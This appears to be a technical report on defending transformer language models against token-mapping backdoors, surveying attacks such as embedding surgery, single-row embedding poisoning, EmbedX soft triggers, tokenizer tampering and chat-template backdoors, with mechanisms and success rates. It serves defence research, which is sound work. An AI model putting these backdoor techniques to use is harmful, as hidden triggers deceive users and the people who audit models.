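# Embedding-layer sanitisation against token-mapping backdoors in transformer language models

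## Tokens, embedding tables and backdoors

Embedding-layer sanitisation is a defence against backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into a model and that stays dormant until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the text. Language models compute with numbers, so software first splits the text into short units called tokens, and the model then replaces each token with a stored list of numbers called its vector. An attacker who alters these vectors can turn an innocuous word into a trigger. The defender looks for vectors that show signs of tampering and neutralises them before the model's later layers use them.

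Most of the experiments concern BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Users typically adapt it to classify texts, such as film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. BERT is far smaller than current language models, but it is a convenient example because they also start by looking up a vector for each token.

### From text to the first transformer block

A program called the tokenizer splits a sentence such as "The film was dull" into tokens and gives each one a token number, which is its place in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also puts a special classification token at the start of every input and a separator token at the end, so the four words become six tokens. The sentence might then become 1, 57, 1204, 61, 8933, 2 (these numbers are invented). If a rare word is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer breaks it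 into smaller pieces that are, as *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes* (2020) describes for BERT.

These numbers mean nothing by themselves: token 1204 is not more of anything than token 61. Meaning comes in with the embedding table, a matrix that stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write $V$ for the number of tokens, $d$ for the length of a vector and $E$ for the table. For token number $t$ the model fetches row $t$:

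$$e_t = E_{t,:} = x_t^{\top}E, \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times d}$$

Here $x_t$ is a column vector of $V$ entries, all zero except for a 1 in position $t$. *Normalization of Input-output Shared Embeddings in Text Generation Models* (2020) writes the lookup as a matrix product of this kind, with the table transposed. Multiplying by $x_t$ only selects one row of the table, so a program can copy that row instead.

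The version of BERT used in most of the experiments has an embedding table of 30,522 rows and 768 columns (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Token Unlearning*). The table holds about 23.4 million numbers, a little over a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. Rewriting a single row, which is roughly seven in every million of the model's parameters, can be enough to install a backdoor.

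The row is not quite what the rest of the model receives. BERT adds two more vectors to it, one for the token's position in the text and one that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair:

$$h_i^{0} = E_{t_i,:} + P_{i,:} + S_{s_i,:}$$

*StructBERT* (2019), which describes a variant of the model, stacks these sums into a matrix $H^0$ and writes the later steps as $H^l = \mathrm{Transformer}_l(H^{l-1})$, one for each transformer block (twelve in the smaller BERT). In $H^0$, the vector for "dull" depends only on the token, its position and which sentence it belongs to. In the first block, the attention mechanism lets every token's vector take in information from the others, so the influence of a trigger spreads through the whole sentence. A defender who wants to catch a bad vector before it affects the others has to do so before that block.

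A BERT classifier multiplies the final vector of the classification token by a small matrix to get one score per class. Devlin and colleagues add this matrix to the general-purpose base model and then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on labelled examples. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, including the embedding table. A fine-tuned model without a backdoor can therefore have embedding rows that differ from those in the official base model, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

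### Models that use the table twice

A model that writes text needs a second matrix at its output, to turn its last internal vector into a score for every token it might produce next. Many models use the embedding table for this as well. Press and Wolf recommended the practice in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models. With a shared table, the score of token $j$ given the final internal vector $h$ is

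$$\text{score}_j = h \cdot E_{j,:}$$

plus, in some models, a constant. Suppose somebody changes row $j$ by an amount $\Delta$. The input side of the model changes only for texts that contain token $j$. On the output side, the score of token $j$ shifts by $h \cdot \Delta$ at every step of every text, whether or not the token has appeared. Editing the row therefore also changes how readily the model produces that token. This holds for the attacker's edit and equally for the defender's repair.

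Sharing one table between input and output is common in smaller models and less so in large ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that share a table, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among those with separate ones. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share the table, and those with 8 billion or more do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 models, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as sharing it too.

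A shared table also differs from a separate input table. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model, one with a shared table and one without, and fitted a linear map between the matrices. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical directions, the shared table scored 0.719 against the other run's output matrix and 0.525 against its input table. Early in training, the rows of the separate input table all had nearly the same length, while in the shared table length rose with token frequency and fell again for the most common tokens. A rule for spotting abnormal rows in one design may therefore not work for the other.

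The output effect does not occur in BERT classifiers. The base model uses the same embedding table for input and output, but fine-tuning for classification replaces the output layer, so a row can affect the answer only through the input. Experiments on these classifiers therefore cannot show how a repair would affect the text a model generates.

### Backdoors and the two metrics

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a backdoored model as one that behaves as expected on clean inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output on inputs that carry the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence, a grammatical construction or a topic. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests thinking of triggers as conditional patterns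 rather than single strings.

This report concerns token-mapping backdoors, a narrower class in which the attack depends on a changed link between a piece of text, its token number and its vector. A trigger token is a token whose presence in the input activates the backdoor.

Researchers judge attacks and defences by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier $f$, a trigger $\tau$ and a target class $y_T$:

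$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(x\oplus\tau)=y_T]$$

$D$ is an ordinary test set, $x\oplus\tau$ is a text with the trigger inserted, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $D'$ contains only texts that do not belong to the target class. Cheng and colleagues call the success rate on $D'$ the label flip rate. In a balanced two-class test, half the texts already have the attacker's label, so including them would give even a clean model a success rate of about 50%.

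The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose a user tests a film-review classifier on 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable, and it gets 920 right, misclassifying 40 favourable and 40 unfavourable reviews. An attacker has altered the embedding row of one meaningless token so that the classifier labels any review containing it as favourable, but none of the test reviews contains that token.

| Model | Correct on ordinary reviews | Unfavourable reviews that come out favourable once they contain the trigger |
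|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 920 of 1,000 | 40 of 500 |
| Backdoored | 920 of 1,000 | 500 of 500 |

The figures in the first column are identical because the altered row never enters the computation, so the classifier returns the same answer on every review, including the ones it gets wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that their own attack likewise leaves the prediction unchanged when the trigger word is absent from the input. A larger test set of ordinary reviews would not help expose the backdoor unless it contained the trigger token. Even if the token appeared in two unfavourable reviews out of 1,000, accuracy would drop by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The untouched model has an 8% "attack success rate" (the 40 in the last column) from ordinary errors alone, so a defence that brings the rate down to about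 that level may have removed the backdoor's entire effect.

Real backdoored models come close to this picture, including those whose attackers retrained more than one row. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT in seven ways on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Every attack reached a success rate of 100%. The backdoored models' clean accuracy averaged 91.70%, against 92.32% for a clean model, and one scored slightly higher than the clean model. The worst scored 89.79%, a loss of about two and a half points, but a user with nothing to compare it with would hardly be suspicious.

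### What the defender has to work with

Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wants a classifier but lacks the data or computing power to train a good one, and so downloads a fine-tuned BERT from a stranger. The user has a small set of clean labelled examples and can fetch the original BERT from its official repository. The user could discard the download and fine-tune the official model instead, but with 64 clean examples this reached only 76.10% on SST-2, about 16 points below what the full training set gives. The user therefore has good reason to keep the stranger's model if the backdoor can be removed.

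Models made by strangers are plentiful. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing them, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads from the site to models derived from other models by supervised fine-tuning. The help available to a defender varies from case to case.

Defenders can often obtain the official base model, since so many shared models descend from a few well-known ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such family trees across 1.86 million models. A trusted copy is a version that the defender assumes to be clean, usually this official base. If the base model itself contained a backdoor, comparing other models with it would not reveal that backdoor. The trusted copy can also be an imperfect match for the model being checked, because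 third parties routinely compress, repackage and republish models, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of changes. Some defenders have no trusted copy at all, which is the case that *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses.

A few dozen or a few hundred clean examples are usually easy to find, but the stranger's training data are harder to get. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Defences that need the suspect data suit defenders who do the fine-tuning themselves, on a dataset from elsewhere, and fear that someone has planted examples in it. Jiang and colleagues work in that setting.

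All of this assumes that the defender can open the model file. Li and colleagues rank defenders by access, from those who have all the parameters to those who see only the output text. If a company provides a model only through an interface, outside users cannot read the embedding table, so only the company could sanitise it.

### Where a defender can step in

The route from training to answer offers five places to act:

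- The training data. A defender who holds them can look for poisoned examples, drop them and train on the rest.
- The tokenizer files. These are separate from the weights, and whoever controls them decides which string a token number stands for, as *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) points out. A perfectly healthy row can then sit behind the wrong word. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends digital signatures and hashes, short fingerprints of a file that reveal any change to it.
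- The stored rows. The defender inspects the embedding table once, before putting the model to use, and replaces whatever looks wrong.
- The vectors of a prompt. Here the file stays as it is, and a filter examines the vectors of each incoming text between the lookup and the first transformer block. The cost recurs with every text.
- The other weights. Mixing them with those of a clean model, pruning some of them away or training further can break the backdoor wherever it sits. The lifecycle survey warns that a malicious adapter, a small add-on file of extra weights, can change a model's behaviour without touching the base weights at all. Inspecting the base model's embedding table would then turn up nothing.

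In this report, "embedding-layer sanitisation" covers work on the stored rows of the embedding table and on a prompt's embedding vectors, while "weight-level removal" covers work on the model's other parameters. The two can complement each other, and Zhang and colleagues use both in one defence.

### What "embedding" refers to

"Embedding-layer sanitisation" is a descriptive label for a family of methods that go by other names in the papers. Zhang and colleagues use "embedding purification", and Jiang and colleagues use "backdoor token unlearning". The word "embedding" causes more confusion than these names because its meaning varies between papers. Zeng and colleagues use "embedding space" for the set of internal vectors deep inside the model, for instance after the ninth of 32 layers. In the notation above, that is $H^9$, while the embedding table feeds $H^0$. Li and colleagues discuss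 an attack on the vectors of input tokens and the BEEAR defence, which works on those deeper layers, under the single heading "Embedding Backdoors".

Each row of the embedding table is a list of numbers stored in a file and is the same for every text, so a defender can compare it with the same row in a trusted copy. A vector at a deeper layer, such as the ninth, is computed only when the model processes a particular text and depends on the surrounding tokens, so there is no stored entry to check or replace. Here, "embedding" always means the input table and its rows, and the deeper vectors are called hidden states.

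## Backdoors written into the embedding table

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published three designs that plant a backdoor through the embedding table. Embedding surgery gives a rare word a vector built from words associated with the target class, then trains the whole model from that starting point. Embedding poisoning changes only one row of the table. EmbedX trains the deeper layers to respond to one particular vector, then moves the rows of several tokens towards it. For a defender, the most important difference between these designs is how much of the backdoor sits in the table, because that limits what repairing the table can achieve.

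### Embedding surgery

A user's fine-tuning may overwrite a backdoor planted in a general-purpose model. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) pointed out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that the embedding table is partly protected from this. When a user fine-tunes a BERT classifier, a token's row changes appreciably only if the token occurs in the training texts. If the trigger token is rare enough, its row stays almost exactly as the attacker left it.

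Embedding surgery makes use of this. The attacker picks ten words that go strongly with the target class (for favourable film reviews, one would expect words like "great" and "amazing"), takes their rows from a clean fine-tuned model and averages them:

$$v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} E_{w_i,:}$$

The vector $v$ then replaces the trigger token's row in the embedding table. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to each of the ten words and keep the direction they share. A meaningless string such as "cf" therefore enters the first transformer block with an embedding like that of a generic word of praise.

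After the surgery, the attacker trains all the model's weights on texts that contain the trigger, with a correction meant to stop the user's later fine-tuning from removing the backdoor. The finished model, which Kurita and colleagues call RIPPLES, therefore differs from a clean one in the trigger rows and in every layer above them.

They tested it on BERT with five rare strings as triggers, and fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean data, as a victim would, before measuring the results. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The success rate stayed at 100% when the attacker had only other review datasets, not the victim's own data. On a test of offensive comments, the success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%.

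The attack was less effective on spam. It got 57.8% of spam e-mails past the filter, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's data and put thirty triggers into each chain of e-mails. The researchers suspected that the triggers could not outweigh the repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes and drugs, which make spam easy to recognise.

Another experiment used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers. The success rate was again 100%, with clean accuracy at 92%. Nobody has to insert an odd string into the text with this kind of trigger, because the model classifies any review that mentions the company as favourable.

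To see how much of the attack's effect comes from the embedding row, Kurita and colleagues tested the attack's components separately under harder conditions, in which the victim fine-tunes with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Their results span four cases that differ in the data available to the attacker.

| What the attacker did | Attack success rate on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 6.3% |
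| Surgery only | 30.1–38.6% |
| Training only | 10.3–50.5% |
| Surgery, then training | 50.0–63.1% |
| Training, then surgery | 25.7–38.0% |

Setting one embedding row to the average of the rows for ten favourable words was enough to flip about a third of the unfavourable reviews in a model that the attacker had not otherwise changed. The last line is the most informative for a defender. When the researchers replaced the trained row with this average, the poisoned weights flipped no more reviews than clean weights with the same row. This hints that the poisoned weights were tuned to the row they had been trained with and responded to little else, but the researchers did not restore the original row and measure the remaining effect.

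The attack moves the trigger's row away from its position in the official base model and towards the embeddings of words from the target class. The row is unlikely to match the exact average of those embeddings, because later training shifts it again. The other layers also differ from the base model, but this is true of any fine-tuned model, and the differences are hard to interpret. The change in the trigger's row is stronger evidence because the token is rare, so benign fine-tuning would hardly have moved it.

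### Embedding poisoning: one row and nothing else

Yang and colleagues dropped the second half of the attack in 2021. Their method freezes the entire model except for the trigger's row and searches for the vector which, placed in that row, pushes any text into the target class. They call the result a "super word" vector. Surgery can only borrow a meaning from existing words, whereas this search may settle at a point where no real word lies. It has one restriction: the new vector keeps the length of the old one. With $t^{*}$ for the trigger token and $E'$ for the altered table,

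$$E'_{t,:} = E_{t,:}\ \text{ for all } t \neq t^{*}, \qquad \lVert E'_{t^{*},:}\rVert = \lVert E_{t^{*},:}\rVert$$

and every other parameter of the model stays as it was.

An attacker who alters so little needs no data from the victim's task. Anyone who retrains a whole model on unrelated text ruins it, and Yang and colleagues showed as much with BadNets, the standard comparison method, which trains the full model on texts that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. When they gave it only general text from Wikipedia articles, clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.55% to 62.39%, and on IMDb, a set of longer film reviews, to 50.08%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The single-row attack did its work with the same text and left accuracy alone:

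| Test set | Success, using data from the task | Success, using Wikipedia text only | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 100% | 100% | 92.55%, 92.55% |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 99.24% | 98.61% | 93.58%, 93.57% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 100% | 99.94% | 97.03%, 97.00% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 100% | 100% | 91.56%, 91.56% |
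| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 100% | 100% | 91.41%, 91.38% |

The loss of 0.01 points on IMDb amounts to a few reviews out of 25,000, presumably ones that happened to contain the trigger token.

The attack was less effective on long texts, where a single token has less influence among the other words. A vector fitted on SST-2 sentences, which are about ten words long, worked on only 73.11% of Amazon reviews, which are nearly eighty words long. Fitting the vector on longer passages solved the problem, and the attacker could make these as long as necessary because any general text was suitable.

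An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model by altering one row for each. On a version of the film-review test with five grades, Yang and colleagues altered five rows so that each trigger forced a different grade. All five triggers worked nearly every time, and clean accuracy remained at 54.59%. The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates between 98.33% and 100% afterwards, because the rare token's row hardly changes during fine-tuning, as in embedding surgery.

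These results are from 2021 on BERT, and it is less clear how well the attack works on larger models. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *EmbedX* and obtained a success rate of 72.5%. They do not say which model or dataset that figure comes from, and they may not have tuned the attack as carefully as their own method. Still, success rates on older models do not always hold on newer ones. In their survey, Li and colleagues (2026) retested BadEdit, an attack that edits weights in the inner layers and had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. Its success rate never exceeded 40% on three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

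Single-row poisoning changes exactly one row of the embedding table per trigger. It changes only the row's direction, so a search for unusually long or short vectors misses it. A defender who had the model from before the attack could find the row at once by comparing the two tables. But the victim usually has only the official base model, and a comparison with that also shows the rows that fine-tuning changed.

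### EmbedX and the soft trigger

A trigger word that some users write often may be rare among others. Yan and colleagues give the example of "truck", which Americans use often but British users replace with "lorry". An attacker who wants both words to work would ordinarily have to retrain the model for the second, which may weaken the backdoor's response to the first. EmbedX avoids this retraining by separating the trigger signal from any particular word.

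The attack uses a soft trigger, a vector that is not itself a word but that cues the hidden behaviour. The attacker first finds a vector that already nudges the model towards the desired output, then trains the deeper weights through an adapter until the model reliably produces that output when the vector is among its inputs and behaves normally otherwise. The training also keeps the hidden states of triggered texts close to those of ordinary texts, which makes the backdoor harder to detect in the deeper layers.

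At this point the backdoor exists, but users have no ready way of setting it off. They type words, and no word in the vocabulary has the soft trigger as its vector. In the last step the attacker therefore moves the rows of chosen tokens towards the soft trigger. Yan and colleagues call these tokens "fuses". Writing $\varphi$ for the soft trigger and $y_T$ for the attacker's output, the arrangement is

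$$\{t_1, t_2, \dots, t_m\} \longrightarrow \varphi \longrightarrow y_T$$

This mapping is many-to-one. The embedding table maps any number of tokens to the same vector, $\varphi$, and the deeper weights map that vector to one behaviour. The attack limits how far each token's row moves so that the token keeps much of its old meaning, and the deeper layers tolerate the remaining distance to $\varphi$. A defender who looks for tokens with identical rows may therefore find none.

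Yan and colleagues tested the attack on BLOOM-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-9B, using four classification tasks: SST-2, IMDb, Twitter hate speech detection and six-way emotion classification. On each task they installed one trigger and then added two more in turn. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. Clean accuracy was between 89.2% and 98.0%, but they compared it only with that of other backdoored models, so these results don't show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy. They did include a clean model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and describe the attacked models' accuracy there as comparable.

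The large difference was in time. The comparison methods were BadNets and CBA, a newer attack that requires two triggers to occur together.

| Attack | Installing the first trigger | Adding each further trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 26–97 minutes | 2.6–9.8 minutes |
| CBA | 31–115 minutes | 7–27 minutes |
| EmbedX | 27–103 minutes | 0.31–0.72 seconds |

EmbedX has no advantage at the start, because the deeper weights need training anyway. After that, adding a new trigger only requires changing its vector, while the other two methods require running poisoned texts through billions of parameters again.

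As BadNets and CBA learned new triggers, their success rates on earlier ones fell by roughly 10% to 40%, whereas EmbedX's rate did not fall. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found that a model trained in the usual way can hold several triggers without interference when an attacker plants them together, so the forgetting probably comes from adding them one after another. They also report that triggers with similar embeddings keep working when some of their tokens are swapped. EmbedX relies on a related tolerance, since its embedding rows only have to be close to the soft trigger.

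In their survey, Li and colleagues independently retested EmbedX on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and on Qwen3-4B, using two tasks (SST-2 and a set of news articles) and three trigger tokens for each. The attack succeeded every time in all 18 configurations, with clean accuracy between 90% and 96%. These models use the same embedding table for input and output, so changing a row can also affect the text they write. Neither these tests nor the original ones measured that side effect, which might help a defender detect the backdoor.

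### Common words as triggers

Before EmbedX, attackers mostly chose rare strings as triggers. Kurita and colleagues argued that a common trigger would activate in unrelated texts, making the attack easy to notice, and that fine-tuning would probably overwrite the trigger. The simple checks proposed by Kurita's and Yang's groups therefore focus on rare words.

Yan and colleagues added ten everyday words to LLaMA3-8B as backdoor triggers, one at a time: "lorry", "truck", "compliance", "honestly", "report", "secret", "btw", "balance", "debug" and "dataset". The backdoor was meant to make the model answer any instruction containing a trigger with an invitation to click on a malicious link, and it did so in 98% to 99% of cases. A defender who inspected only rare words would have missed all ten triggers.

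Common triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary users can set off the backdoor by accident. The researchers' false-trigger rate of 1% doesn't measure this, since it covers only prompts that do not contain the trigger. If somebody asks for help with a report and sets off the backdoor, that counts as a success. A trigger this common would affect many people quickly, and some of them would complain. An attacker might accept that, or might choose a word that is common in one profession and seldom used outside it.

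Word frequency also matters to a defender who has a trusted copy to compare against. Fine-tuning changes the rows of common words more than those of rare ones, so a tampered row for a common word is harder to distinguish from rows that fine-tuning changed.

EmbedX also worked across languages. With a separate trigger word for each of English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, its success rate on BLOOM-7B and LLaMA2-7B was between 96.4% and 100%. Li and colleagues write that even synonyms the attacker never registered activate the backdoor. Yan and colleagues' experiments do not support this, because the triggers they report in other languages were words whose vectors they had deliberately moved. The distinction affects how much a defender has to find, because if every working trigger has an altered row, the list of altered rows is also the list of triggers.

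Several tests used misspellings such as "gogle" and "facbok" as triggers, which a tokenizer may well split into pieces. Yan and colleagues describe one vector per trigger word and do not discuss this case. If the attack alters a fragment's row, every other word containing that fragment also uses the altered row, and a defender who finds it will see a piece of a word instead of the whole trigger.

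### Where the backdoor is stored

After single-row poisoning, a defender who finds every altered row and restores its original values recovers the earlier model exactly. The attacker changed nothing else, so no part of the backdoor can remain in the other layers.

After an EmbedX attack, the same repair makes the known trigger tokens harmless by removing their link to $\varphi$. The backdoor behaviour is stored in the deeper weights, however, and these still respond to $\varphi$ (the second arrow in the diagram). Anyone who still has the soft trigger and can write to the table again can connect a new word to it in under a second. If the defender misses one of ten altered rows, that token still works at full strength, because it never depended on the other nine.

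The moved rows also depend on the deeper weights. If a defender manages to train or prune the response to $\varphi$ out of those weights and leaves the table alone, the rows lose most of their effect, apart from whatever influence the soft trigger had on the model before the attack. With single-row poisoning, a defender cannot simply remove the weights that the vector exploits, because the model needs them for its ordinary work, such as letting favourable words lead to a favourable verdict.

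## Mappings altered outside the embedding table

In the three designs above, the attacker rewrites rows of the embedding table, so a defender can look for the changes by comparing the table with a suitable trusted copy. An attacker can also leave every stored row alone and change how text is mapped to rows. The model then fetches an unaltered vector that belongs to a different word.

### Genuine rows behind the wrong words

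An example model has a vocabulary of four words, each with a vector of two numbers. In its altered tokenizer, "good" and "bad" have swapped token IDs, and everything else matches the official release.

| Word | Official number | Vector the model should receive | Altered number | Vector it does receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | (0.1, 0.0) | 0 | (0.1, 0.0) |
| film | 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | 1 | (0.2, 0.7) |
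| good | 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.1) |
| bad | 3 | (−0.8, 0.1) | 2 | (0.9, 0.1) |

The official number of word $w$ is $n(w)$, and the altered number is $n'(w)$. The model looks up $E_{n'(w),:}$ instead of $E_{n(w),:}$, but the table $E$ is unchanged. A defender who subtracts the trusted copy's table from this one therefore gets zero everywhere. If the attacker had kept the official tokenizer and exchanged rows 2 and 3 of the table instead, a classifier would give the same wrong answers, but the subtraction would expose both rows.

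NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a realistic attack on BERT's tokenizer. An attacker who can write to the tokenizer file gives "deny" the token ID of "allow", so the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". The two words then share one ID, which common tokenizer software permits. The file is plain text, which makes it much easier to edit than the weights, and one tokenizer may serve hundreds of models derived from the same base.

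### Replacing the tokenizer

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, turned this into a full attack. They replaced only the tokenizer in public models and did no training. In the substitution variant, the altered tokenizer gives the trigger word another word's token number, as in the toy example. In the insertion variant, it keeps the trigger word but adds one or more tokens next to it, so that the model receives a loaded word the user never typed.

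They tried both variants on nine models, covering the three main types of tokenizer. They measured performance on clean text from 0 to 100, with a different metric for each task: AUC for sentiment (how well the model ranks favourable texts above unfavourable ones), F1 for finding names (which penalises both missed names and false finds) and BLEU for translation (overlap with a human translation).

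| Task | Variant | Attack success rate | Loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Substitution | 78–87% | 0.3–1.2 points |
| Sentiment | Insertion | 70–97% | 0.5–4.5 points |
| Finding names | Substitution | 100% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Finding names | Insertion | 80–92% | 0.3–4.3 points |
| Translation | Either | 100% | None |

These success rates mean something different from those of a trained backdoor, because the weights contain no hidden behaviour and the model processes the wrong input normally. The attack's 100% success rate on name recognition is almost guaranteed, since the name is missing from the model's input. Sentiment is harder to change because one word does not always determine it. The SST-2 sentiment figures are also imprecise. Every success rate on that dataset is a whole multiple of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 sentences, where one sentence changes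 the rate by about three percentage points.

The losses on clean text occur because the attack also affects words the attacker did not target, which does not happen when only the row of a meaningless token is poisoned. In the toy vocabulary, the attacker may care only about "good", but "bad" now has the wrong vector too. Huang and colleagues explain the larger losses from insertion in a similar way: the more word fragments the attacker has to repurpose, the more often those fragments appear in clean text. On translations of texts without the trigger words, the scores before and after the attack were identical.

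These experiments used small, older models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. More recent work has examined the step where the tokenizer turns the model's output numbers back into text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, published by the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) edited a single vocabulary entry of Phi-4, a model that can issue commands to other software. The model output the correct token numbers, but the software received a different command. The article demonstrates this in several cases but gives no success rates. It also notes that fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so a tampered tokenizer passes into every model derived from the original. Repairing embedding rows would not help, because the damage happens after the model has finished computing.

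### A token that misbehaves only after a transplant

Developers sometimes combine models from different families, whose vocabularies only partly overlap. Tokenizer transplantation makes this possible by giving one model (the base) the tokens that only the other (the donor) has. Developers can easily copy each token's spelling, but the base also needs a new vector for it, because the donor's vector would be meaningless in the base's embedding space.

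A common solution uses the tokens that both models share. The software expresses the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the base's vectors for those tokens:

$$x^{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, a_j^{\text{donor}}, \qquad x^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, a_j^{\text{base}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th shared token and $\beta_j$ its weight. This works as long as the shared tokens are related to each other in similar ways in both models. Otherwise, the same weights can produce very different vectors. Suppose the first number of a vector strongly influences what a model writes next and the second hardly matters. The models share two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the donor, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the base. A new token with weights −1 and +1 then has the vector (0, 1) in the donor, where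 it has little effect, and (1, 0) in the base, where it has a strong effect.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* describes an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker adds one token and its row to a donor model, leaving the donor's other weights, the base model and the transplant software unchanged. The token is inert in the donor, but after the transplant the base model starts to output it in its answers. This happens without a trigger word in the prompt, so the attack is related to trigger-token backdoors but is not one itself. Depending on the string the attacker attached to the token, the output may contain garbage, an insult within an otherwise sensible answer, or a covert mark.

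The researchers tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, measuring how often the planted token appeared at least once in an answer. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the base model's answers on one or more sets of prompts, but in no more than 5% of the donor's. In 7 pairs, the attack failed even when the base model's threshold was lowered to 20%, with the same limit for the donor, so its success depends heavily on which models are paired. With Gemma-2-2B as the donor and a separate row prepared for each of 13 base models, the average rate exceeded 99% in eight of the base models, while the donor's rate stayed at or below 3% on every set of prompts.

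A defender cannot compare an added token's row with the trusted copy, which has no row for that token. The missing row does not by itself prove tampering, because honest developers also add tokens, and after a transplant every token that came from the donor lacks a counterpart in the official base model. The donor's official release is a more useful reference because its vocabulary lacks the planted entry.

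Other ways of detecting or removing the token also fell short. The planted rows looked geometrically ordinary, so any filter strict enough to reject them would also have rejected many natural tokens. Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious tokens, missed the attack in all 20 pairs. Mixing the weights with those of a clean model left the planted direction intact, presumably because the clean model had nothing to mix into that row. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. On Wikipedia passages, the rate stayed above 87%.

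### Run-time code and chat templates

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Embedding Poisoning* that code supplied with a model can alter embedding vectors while the model runs. The stored weights do not change, so inspecting the embedding table cannot reveal the alteration.

An attacker can also alter the chat template, again leaving the weights alone. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text a model expects, with markers for who is speaking. An altered template can insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. This changes the text but not the mapping, since each token, including those of the hidden instruction, still gets its correct number and vector.

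In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the trigger phrase cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15% in tests covering eighteen models, with no measurable loss on ordinary prompts. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more uneven results with a template that told six open models to give a fixed label to any text containing a trigger word. On SST-2, the success rate was 99.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 47% for the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini. A clean model scores 50% because the test set includes texts that already belong to the target class, so the backdoor had no visible effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suspect that weaker models are worse at following the planted instruction.

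Defenders should distinguish template attacks from vocabulary attacks because a check for one can miss the other. Encoding plain sentences with the suspect tokenizer doesn't run the template, so this test misses any changes to it. A tokenizer with an ordinary template can still have two swapped vocabulary entries. Developers usually distribute the template as part of the tokenizer package, so a comparison with the official release has to cover the whole package.

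### Comparing tokenizers

The quickest check is to compare the hash of each tokenizer file with that of the official file. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an audit that flagged adapters whose tokenizer files did not match the base model's. This check is not enough on its own. In the audit, an adapter made for Llama 3 passed when paired with Llama 3.1, and the model's output looked plausible in a brief test. Only the base model's name in the adapter's description revealed the mismatch. The audit shows that comparing hashes is practical, but it gives no detection rate for deliberate tampering.

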